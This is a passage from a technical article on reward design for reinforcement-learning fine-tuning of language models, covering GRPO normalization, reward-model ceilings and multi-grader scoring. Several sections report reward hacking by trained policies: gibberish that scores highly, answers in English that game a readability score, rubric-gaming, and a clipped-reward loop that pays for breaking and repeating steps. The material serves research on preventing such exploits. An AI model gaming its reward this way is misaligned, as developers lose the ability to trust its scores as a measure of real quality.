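Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward for each is 0.8 if they are the same and 2.4 if they differ. The two rewards are equal in both cases, so subtracting their mean always gives zero. The model learns nothing from the bonus for being different. In larger groups, a bonus for pairwise differences keeps a fraction

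(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of its proper weight. That is a third in a group of four and three-sevenths in a group of eight, and it stays below half however large the group.

Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward designed to make its answers match the real distribution of opinion there. They measured the squared difference between the two distributions on new questions:

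| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Corrected estimator with α = 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, so GRPO with groups of two made the model a much worse match for public opinion. On 97 percent of the questions, the trained model gave the same answer at least 90 percent of the time, and that answer was usually the majority's. Adding the division left the error about the same, at 0.51.

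The corrected estimator, which they call Team-GRPO, rewards a response for what it adds to the group:

A_k = R(group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without k)

R is the total reward, recalculated for the responses in parentheses. Removing one response from a group of two leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the researchers estimate the second term from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

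They also trained the model on open-ended requests, with a reward that multiplied each response's quality by its difference from the others. With groups of two, ten answers from the GRPO model included an average of 2.7 distinct ones, compared with 4.6 for Team-GRPO and 4.3 for the untrained model. Asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 as its answer seven times out of ten. Its individual answers scored higher for quality, at 9.0 against 8.5 for Team-GRPO, so a developer who evaluated one answer at a time would have preferred it despite its loss of variety.

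A larger bonus can sometimes compensate. If the bonus depends only on how different two responses are, tripling it in groups of four corrects the average update exactly. No multiplier works in groups of two. When the reward multiplies difference by quality, no multiplier is exact for any group size.

### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation gives each question a suitable step size. A long step can overshoot where the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move. They prove that for pass-or-fail rewards this rate of change, called curvature, is at most a constant times p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong therefore have little curvature and allow longer steps, which the division provides.

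In their model, the division improves the guaranteed speed of learning when

2.5 × (average standard deviation within a question) < 1

The average standard deviation must therefore be below 0.4. A question that the model gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it gets right 10 percent of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The condition fails if the model gets every question right about half the time, but is easy to meet when many questions are very easy or very hard. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer to each question, and updates that don't interfere with one another.

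Real training only roughly meets these assumptions. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between an estimate of curvature and the variance of the reward. Updates for different questions were almost independent at first but interfered with each other more as training went on.

The division nonetheless helped that model learn grade-school math. Accuracy was the same with and without it for the first 100 rounds. By round 300, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern in a single run on a hard training set. Dividing made no measurable difference when that model had already solved most of the training set. These results fit the theory, which predicts the largest gains when the remaining questions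 vary widely in difficulty.

### The case for keeping the original scale

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") is a version of GRPO that removes the division. According to Bay and Yearick, its developers objected to the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. Without the division, an improvement of one percentage point counts equally on every question, which suits a developer who wants the highest average accuracy. A developer who cares most about problems that the model can rarely solve may prefer the unequal weights.

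Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, object to dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a whole batch, as PPO implementations often do. As the policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages and updates should shrink toward zero. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them again. If the remaining advantages are mostly critic errors of about 0.01, they become advantages of about 1.

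Qi and colleagues also point out that subtracting the batch mean can reverse the sign of an advantage. In a batch with a mean of 0.2, the subtraction turns an advantage of 0.1 into −0.1. This is the weaker objection, because subtracting the same constant from every advantage leaves the average update unchanged.

Their alternative, BPCO, leaves the advantages alone and limits the critic's predictions instead. If rewards must lie between R_min and R_max, the average reward must too, but an ordinary critic can predict any number. BPCO converts the critic's output z into the prediction

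V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

For pass-or-fail rewards, an output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. Unlike a cap on rewards, this limit rules out only predictions that can't be right, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The Atari program C51, by contrast, limited predicted returns to 10, although good play in some games could earn more.

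Qi and colleagues developed the method on 1,460 math problems that a small model could already solve at least sometimes, so a sound algorithm should have reached nearly 100 percent. With an ordinary critic, some predictions fell outside the possible range and training was unstable. Limiting the predictions to that range stabilized training. Removing advantage normalization then left training performance about the same and improved results on a separate math exam.

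Removing normalization brought only a modest gain on a larger set of 40,300 problems. Qi and colleagues suggest this was because training was still far from the point where advantages should shrink. The bounded critic also raised both training reward and exam scores on this set. The full BPCO method matched or beat a group-based method while sampling one response per prompt instead of 16, though both used the same total number of responses. BPCO needs a known range of rewards and extra computing power for the critic, and the tests covered only math and answers graded against a rubric.

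### When to divide

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes most sense when a reliable checker gives pass-or-fail rewards and the questions vary widely in difficulty, but even then the evidence is mixed. In Wang's final ALFWorld tests without the bonus, the version that didn't divide completed 58 percent of its tasks, compared with 43 percent for a matching run that did. ALFWorld also has a pass-or-fail outcome, but the reward included a small penalty for invalid actions. Division would have enlarged that penalty in groups where every attempt failed, which may explain why the result differs from the one in grade-school math.

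A format or length penalty could cause the same problem on a math task. The division is also risky with graded scores, because two almost equally good answers can get very different advantages. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined several scores for writing and instruction-following into a reward between 0 and 1, and trained their models without the division. On such a scale, the difference between 0.80 and 0.78 could come from the judge's opinion of one minor criterion, but in a group of two the division would turn these scores into advantages of 1 and −1.

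Another option is to leave out groups whose rewards barely differ. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples other questions to replace them. This takes a lot of extra sampling, since 44 percent of groups of eight would be discarded in the math data that Bay and Yearick used. A program that adds a bonus has to check the task result alone, because even a tiny bonus makes the total rewards unequal.

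Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, rank prompts by reward variance and train only on those near the top. They found that low-variance prompts contributed almost nothing to learning the task, while the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output kept changing the policy just as strongly. Filtering improved performance on planning, math, web navigation and coding tasks. It also removes most groups whose rewards differ only by a small bonus, but it excludes the hardest questions until the model starts to solve some of them.

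## Putting a ceiling on a reward model's score

A reward model only estimates how good a response is, unlike a math checker, which can establish whether an answer is right. Because the highest scores are often mistakes, a ceiling on a reward model's score is easier to justify than most caps on reward. In one comparison, a policy trained on unlimited scores lost almost every contest with the model it started from, while a policy trained on smoothly bounded scores won 71 percent. A limit that moved with the scores, however, did no better than no limit. A ceiling doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it removes the incentive to improve past that point.

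### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Training on a score selects for the scorer's errors as well as for quality. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score usually equals the quality, but a flaw in the scorer adds 10 to the score of one response in 10,000.

| Responses scoring above | Share that exploit the flaw | Average true quality |
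|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.0 |

Favoring responses with higher reward model scores improves quality up to a point and then undoes the improvement. If scores were capped at 3, a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model would have no advantage over a very good one.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a small language model trained on raw scores. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the model strung together technical and cosmic phrases that meant almost nothing. Asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it praised the Caribbean at length and compared no prices. The paper also compares the reward model's scores with the preferences of a larger language model used as a judge. The two agreed fairly well until the reward model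 gave a response about an 80 percent chance of beating a reference response. Above that, higher scores were a poor guide to the judge's preferences.

A likely reason is that the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, examined four language models on 15 datasets. In their own reward model's internal representation, the trained policy's responses that exploited the score were outliers compared with the starting model's responses, while its ordinary responses were not.

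### Heavy-tailed errors

The flaw in the table adds a fixed amount, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors with no upper limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying almost identical to the reference model, so a KL penalty hardly restrains it.

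Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds x is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.08. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. The policy could get the same gain by producing them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence would fall to 0.00015. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would take a divergence of 50.

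A ceiling of 5 on each score prevents this, because responses that appear 1 percent of the time can then add only about 0.05 to the average. Putting the ceiling on the average score instead would not help. The policy could still get close to the ceiling through rare, enormous errors while barely increasing its KL divergence, and its other responses would be no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so sequences with even higher scores may exist.

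Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. Yet policies do exploit reward models whose scores look light-tailed, which the researchers attribute to errors that depend on quality. In one of their examples, only responses of ordinary quality, between −1 and 1, have any error. If those errors are spread widely enough, almost all of the highest scores go to ordinary responses, even though nothing in the example is heavy-tailed.

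Later work extends both parts of this argument. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) finds that a heavy-tailed gap can do harm even when independence is not assumed.

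Training may also create heavy tails that the starting model's responses don't have. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, saw scores gradually develop a long tail during ordinary PPO training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports the same effect when a policy attacks a reward model with unusual token sequences. Under a KL penalty, true quality (measured by a separate reward model) rose and then collapsed. It usually rose and leveled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which increases more when rare responses become much more common. In the example with errors above 1,000 and above a million, one version of that divergence is about 4.6 for both, so the penalty doesn't shrink as errors get rarer.

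### Five ways to limit a score

In these formulas, r is the reward model's score and r_ref is its score for a reference response to the same prompt. The running mean and standard deviation of the scores are μ and s, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores so far.

| Method | Formula | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | min(r, c) | None | c |
| Running clip | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | μ − s, which moves | μ + s, which moves |
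| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 0 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln σ(r − r_ref) | None | 0 |
| Centered sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the others, min-max scaling never flattens. At any moment it only shifts and rescales the scores, so a new record score still gets the highest reward. But a record also widens the range, so each point adds less reward. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, each point adds 0.1. After a single score of 45, each point adds 0.02.

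The two sigmoid methods treat good responses alike and bad ones very differently:

| Rise in r − r_ref | Gain with log-sigmoid | Gain with centered sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| From −5 to −4 | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The log-sigmoid gives almost full credit for making a terrible response slightly less terrible, while the centered sigmoid gives the most credit for improvements near the reference, where the policy usually starts.

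Subtracting r_ref matters because the reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change those comparisons. If every response to a prompt scores around 8, a sigmoid of the raw score is close to 1 for all of them, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. After the subtraction, the sigmoid is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference. Fu and colleagues therefore call their method Preference as Reward (PAR). They averaged over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

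Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid by treating a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference. They compare a response with a 99 percent chance of beating the reference to one with a 99.9 percent chance. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a reward model probably can't measure it. With a KL weight of 1, training on raw scores still multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other by about ten, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01.

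For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". At every level of KL divergence, the transformed scores produced better policies than the raw ones. Those policies also made less use of shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using raw scores.

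The missing floor is useful when a developer adds scores for several qualities, because a high score for one quality can't make up for a poor score on another. Suppose one response has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45 percent chance on helpfulness and a 99 percent chance on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the log-sigmoids instead ranks the responses by the product of their chances, which is 0.81 for the balanced response, about 1.8 times the other's 0.4455.

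### Bounded and unbounded scores compared

Fu and colleagues (revised 2026) tested these methods on Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that agreed with about 70 percent of the preferences in a test set. They had a larger language model compare each policy's answers with the starting model's, and they adjusted the win rates for length because judges tend to favor longer answers.

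| Score used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | Score out of 10 in a conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardized, (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

In a separate test, lower hard ceilings also reduced exploitation of the reward model, as did a stronger KL penalty on raw scores. Improving the reward model by averaging the weights of five models gave a win rate of 60.7 percent without any ceiling. When the researchers continued training for a second pass, the win rates for min-max scaling and the averaged reward model fell, while PAR's stayed high.

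The table overstates the ceiling's value to a careful developer because it shows each policy after a full pass. A policy trained on raw scores gets better before it gets worse, so a developer could stop training at its best point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR only slightly improves the best version reached during training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

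The benefit also varied between models. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores drove the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to zero, while PAR kept training stable. With Qwen3-4B, both versions improved gradually and PAR made little difference. Two of the researchers also judged 200 answers from PAR-trained versions of Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy 70 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent, close to the automated judge's 68.5 percent.

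PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw scores and ended near 62 percent with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores, at 84 percent against 81 with PAR. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works partly by keeping the critic stable, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo a bound on the reward.

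The critic explanation is plausible. Scores are easier for a critic to predict when they all lie between 0 and 1, and A2C, another method with a critic, also failed on raw scores. Its final win rate with Gemma2-2B was 40 percent, compared with about 74 percent for PAR. The formal support is weaker. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², but with their discount factor of 0.999 that limit is a million. A simpler and more informative bound is that a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

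### Why the running clip may have failed

The running clip also sets a ceiling, but it did as badly as using no ceiling. Fu and colleagues don't say why, so any explanation is conjecture.

The most likely cause is that the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. Suppose the mean score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, which puts the ceiling at 3. At first, the policy gains nothing by scoring above 3. But once most responses score about 3, the running mean approaches 3 and the ceiling moves above it. The policy's scores can then rise again, and they eventually reach the range where high scores are mostly errors. PAR compares each response with a fixed starting model, so its ceiling stays in place.

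The moving limits could also have made the critic less accurate, since the same response can earn different rewards at different times. The floor may have contributed too. Fu and colleagues subtract a penalty for excessive length before clipping, so the floor limited how much a very long response could lose. The average length of 3,096 fits this explanation, but answers were even longer with standardized scores, which have no floor.

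Zheng and colleagues had more success with a similar clip. They standardized scores using their running mean and standard deviation, clipped the result, and then subtracted a KL penalty. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. They considered the KL penalty critical, and in one test gave it a weight of 0.05, ten times the weight in Fu's comparison. Without the penalty, some clipped runs looked stable for a while but kept drifting in a way that suggested later collapse. A ceiling that moves with the running statistics may therefore slow the policy's drift without stopping it. The two studies differed in many other ways, including how they prepared the critic, so this comparison can't settle the question.

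### What a ceiling does under a KL penalty

The KL penalty determines how much a difference in score can change the policy. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of response y. The best policy π maximizes

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

while its probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every response:

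r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The relative odds of two responses therefore change by a factor of e^(difference in reward/β).

If all rewards lie within a range of 1, relative odds can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A kind of exploit that the reference model produces once in 100,000 responses could then make up at most 18 percent of the best policy's responses. When β is 0.005, as in Fu's comparison, the factor is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is too large to be a practical limit.

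The sigmoid can still matter at that value, because it also limits differences among high-scoring responses. An exploit that scores 20 points above the reference earns a reward less than 0.007 higher than a good response that scores 5 above it. With β at 0.005, this difference multiplies the exploit's odds over the good response by at most 3.8, compared with e^3000 for raw scores. PAR therefore does little to stop an exploit from displacing bad responses, but it does much more to protect good ones. These figures describe the best possible policy, which a short training run may not reach.

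Smaller scores also make the KL penalty relatively stronger, which could explain some of PAR's advantage at a fixed β. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they compared policies at similar KL divergences. The log-sigmoid needed a smaller penalty weight to reach the same divergence, and the policies trained with it still did better.

### Errors below the ceiling

A ceiling lowers an exploit's score, but the exploit may remain the highest-scoring response. Suppose three honest responses score 2 and an exploit scores 10. Subtracting the mean of 4 gives the exploit an advantage of 6. With a ceiling of 5, the mean is 2.75 and the exploit's advantage is 2.25, so training still makes it more likely. The ceiling removes the advantage entirely only when the honest responses also reach it. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the ceiling doesn't change the exploit's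 advantage in this example.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on cases where a bad response has a positive advantage. They calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign of each response's advantage, and they give less weight in the update to responses whose sign would reverse easily. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, this method beat the alternatives in most settings.

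Another option is to lower only the scores that are uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a reward model that gives a range of possible scores with probabilities, and derive a cautious reward from them:

r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

With β at 1, a response that certainly deserves 5 gets 5. A response equally likely to deserve 10 or 2 gets 2.7, although its average is 6. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the average score would give both responses 5. The method works only if the reward model is uncertain when it is wrong.

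Policies exploit checklist scores even though these are bounded from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on medical and science questions. A language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, between 0 and 1. Three stronger models then reviewed the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy. With a weak checker, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Even with the strong checker, judges who saw no checklist preferred the original model's answers overall.

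*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains part of this problem in terms of incentives. A checklist may give the same credit for a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care as for a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to learn. Capping the total score at 1 doesn't change this difference, so the policy learns to earn the easy points first. The researchers also edited answers to 300 clinical cases to see what earned credit. Naming a specific item without analyzing it earned a lot of credit, and recommending an unjustified high-risk test lost none because no criterion forbade it.

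### When a capped bonus is a good comparison

A capped bonus suits work in which the highest results are weak evidence of what the worker did, as when the maintenance technician's best output depended on strong demand. High reward-model scores can likewise be weak evidence of a response's quality. In the example with the flaw, most responses scoring above 3 are excellent, but most scoring above 4 are exploits. A developer with those figures would put the ceiling between 3 and 4.

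The case for a ceiling is stronger for a reward model's score than it was for the technician's pay, because the technician couldn't create demand. A policy can learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and a developer who sets no ceiling trains it to produce more of them. This argument doesn't depend on saving money, so it also applies to training.

### What a ceiling gives up

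A policy gets no extra reward for improving above a hard ceiling, and very little above the steep section of a sigmoid. This is a serious drawback when high scores are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program rewarded by profit. Very large gains and losses are part of trading, so clipping them would train the program to ignore the outcomes that matter most.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy depends mostly on how the reward model ranks the best responses, because the policy weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the penalty is very weak and quality is a response's percentile among the starting model's responses. A perfect reward model leads the policy to the 100th percentile, while one that ranks the top tenth in reverse leads it to the 90th. A ceiling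 that gives the whole top tenth the same score leads the policy to the 95th on average. The ceiling therefore helps if the reward model ranks the responses above it worse than chance, and hurts if it ranks them better than chance.

Their experiments suggest that developers can improve that ranking. A language model compared pairs of very good answers and added whatever distinguished them to the grading checklist. Training on the original checklists gave a win rate of 21.7 percent on health questions against a stronger model. Refining the checklists with four varied pairs of very good answers raised it to 34.4 percent. Using a single pair of very good answers gave 26.5 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for a single pair of merely good ones. A low ceiling on the score would have discarded much of this extra information.

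PAR's fixed reference raises the same issue as the policy improves. The sigmoid is steepest where the reward model estimates a 50 percent chance that a response beats the reference. At 80 percent, where Fu and colleagues found that scores became unreliable, the curve is 64 percent as steep, so PAR still rewards some dubious improvements. At 95 percent it is 19 percent as steep, so real improvements add little reward either. A developer can restore the incentive by choosing a stronger reference, but this helps only if the reward model still ranks responses accurately at that level.

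## Checking a training setup that combines several of these steps

The steps after a reward ceiling determine whether it has any effect. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel a ceiling completely, and in a slightly different group the same ceiling reverses which responses training encourages. A developer can catch many such problems before training by running a few made-up behaviors through the actual reward code. Others show up only in the training logs, and only if the developer records the right quantities.

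### List every step from raw reward to update

For GRPO with several graders, the list might look like this:

1. Each grader scores the response.
2. The program clips or rescales individual scores.
3. It multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them up, along with any length or format penalty.
4. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. It may normalize again over the whole batch, or clip the advantages.
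6. The training loss adds the KL penalty and PPO's limit on policy change.

For each step, the developer should write down the limits, the weights and whether the mean and standard deviation come from the responses in the group, the batch or all of training so far.

Two methods with the same settings can apply these steps in a different order. RLOO, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL's version of RLOO includes the KL penalty in the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage, unlike in GRPO. The same penalty weight can therefore have a different effect in each method.

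The examples below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. Compared with dividing by n, this makes advantages 13 percent smaller in a group of four and 3 percent smaller in a group of 16.

### The same cap in two groups of four

Suppose a failure gets a reward of 0, an ordinary success 1 and a rare jackpot 50. The setup can apply a cap of 1 to the rewards before normalization or to the advantages after it.

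| Raw rewards | Advantages without a cap | Rewards capped at 1 | Advantages capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 50 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 50 | −0.53, −0.49, −0.49, 1.5 | −1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.53, −0.49, −0.49, 1 |

In the first group, capping the rewards has no effect because it makes both the jackpot and the standard deviation 50 times smaller. In the second group, the same cap makes training encourage ordinary success instead of discouraging it. Capping the advantages weakens the push toward the jackpot in both groups, but training still discourages ordinary success in the second.

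Whether an ordinary success should get a negative advantage depends on how often the policy reaches the jackpot. If it reaches it in one response out of four, an ordinary success is worse than average. If it reaches it once in a thousand, the average reward is below 1, and the negative advantage comes from one lucky response raising the group's mean. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, calls this a sign flip and measures how often it happens by comparing small groups with 128 responses to the same prompt. In a test on grade-school math, deliberately reversing 5 percent of the signs lowered accuracy by about 4 percent.

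Kim's remedy is to subtract the group's median instead of its mean, and to divide by the median distance from that median. In the second group, this would give ordinary successes an advantage of 0 and the jackpot an advantage of 98, so the developer would still need a limit on advantages.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that the second group's loss of contrast is general, because the advantages of all the other responses approach the same value as one reward grows. To measure the effect, they altered one reward in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16. When they shifted that reward by 16 standard deviations, ordinary normalization kept 3.6 percent of the contrast among the other 15 responses. Replacing the mean with an average that resists outliers didn't help, because the outlier still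 inflated the divisor.

What helped was limiting each response's distance from that average before computing the divisor, which kept 52 percent of the contrast. Their formula replaces a distance u with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

which never exceeds κ. With κ at 1 and the median as the average, the second group's advantages become about −1.15, 0, 0 and 1.63, computed with the population standard deviation. The jackpot still ranks first, and failure and ordinary success are far apart again. In training, this change alone raised the average score on five math tests by only 1 percentage point, so the benefit may be small when outliers are rare.

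### Rank a few behaviors before and after

The developer then chooses some behaviors that the reward should rank clearly, such as a good solution, a lazy one, a known exploit and a risky attempt at something better. The developer runs each one through every step on the list and compares the resulting ranking with the one under the raw reward. With GRPO, a response's advantage depends on the rest of its group, so the test needs groups with different mixes of behavior.

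Consider a policy that either hunts for jackpots, with a 10 percent chance of 50 and nothing otherwise, or does the ordinary task for a certain reward of 1. These are the averages for groups with two responses of each kind:

| | Hunting | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 5 | 1 |
| Reward capped at 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Advantage without a cap | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| Advantage with rewards capped at 1 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
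| Advantage without a cap or division | 2 | −2 |

Hunting earns five times as much raw reward, but training discourages it. Removing the cap alone would leave the ranking reversed, so a developer who looked only at the capped rewards would misdiagnose the problem. In 81 percent of these groups, neither hunter finds a jackpot, and after the division, losing by 1 point counts as much as winning by 50. Removing both the cap and the division restores the raw ranking.

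### When several rewards share one divisor

Adding up scores before normalizing them can hide differences between responses. In an example from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), two graders each score two responses 0 or 1. GRPO gives a response that beats the other on both graders the same advantage, 0.71, as one that wins on one grader and ties on the other. GDPO normalizes each grader's scores within the group before adding them, so a response that wins on both graders gets 1.41. Liu, Dong and colleagues also suggest that this can separate responses when every total in the group is equal, but with two equally weighted pass-or-fail graders it can't, because the normalized scores cancel. It can separate responses with equal totals when another response in the group has a different total. For example, if four responses score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the first gets 0.63 and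 the next two get 0.37.

A shared divisor also gives more influence to whichever score varies more. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the variance of the total reward R within a group is exactly the sum of its components' variances and covariances. Component i therefore accounts for the share

Cov(Rᵢ, R) / Var(R)

and the shares add up to 1. Suppose four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 1 for correctness and 4, 2, 2 and 0 for style. Style's share is 120 percent and correctness's is −20 percent. The negative share means that this group trains the model to be wrong, and indeed the two wrong answers have an average advantage of 0.39. Normalizing the two scores separately would give the correct answers an average advantage of 0.25.

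*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in models trained to translate English into readable Japanese. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. With a small Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model got a readability score of 0.99 by answering in English. A language model judge preferred the GRPO model to the original 36 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version that normalized the two scores separately.

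*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that components that move in opposite directions can cause a different problem, because they can cancel and leave a divisor close to zero. If correctness scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 are added to brevity scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.01, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. The last response gets an advantage of 1.5 for a difference of 0.01, and the other correct response gets −0.5, the same as the wrong ones.

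Separate normalization is only a partial remedy because it gives a trivial score as much spread as an important one. This is how a small bonus kept its influence in one of the Dark Room experiments. Dropping the division is also risky. When Liu and colleagues did so while training a small model to use software tools, 0 percent of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76 percent for GRPO and 81 percent for their method, averaged over five runs.

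Adjusting the weights may not help if one reward is much easier to earn. In their math experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded both correct answers and answers under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With their method, this raised accuracy on a hard math competition from 53 to 58 percent, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12 percent.

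### A loss cut short and repaid in installments

Developers sometimes cap the reward for each step of a solution so that a model can't increase its total reward by repeating steps, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). But a cap that applies to losses as well as gains can create a loop in which repeating steps does increase the total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found such a loop in their own reward.

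They train language models on multistep tasks such as simulated housework and online shopping. Each task has a set of conditions, some of which depend on others. A language model reads each attempt and marks where a step meets, breaks or repairs a condition. With the default settings, progress is

Φ = (1/M) × Σ Sᵢ e^(−dᵢ)

M is the number of conditions, and Sᵢ is 1 if condition i is met and 0 if it isn't. The number of links back to the nearest broken prerequisite is dᵢ, and the factor e^(−dᵢ) is 1 if no prerequisite is broken. The reward for a step is the change in Φ, usually clipped to the range −0.3 to 0.3.

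Without the clip, the changes would cancel over any loop, as in potential-based shaping. With it, an agent that has met three conditions in a chain can profit by breaking the first one:

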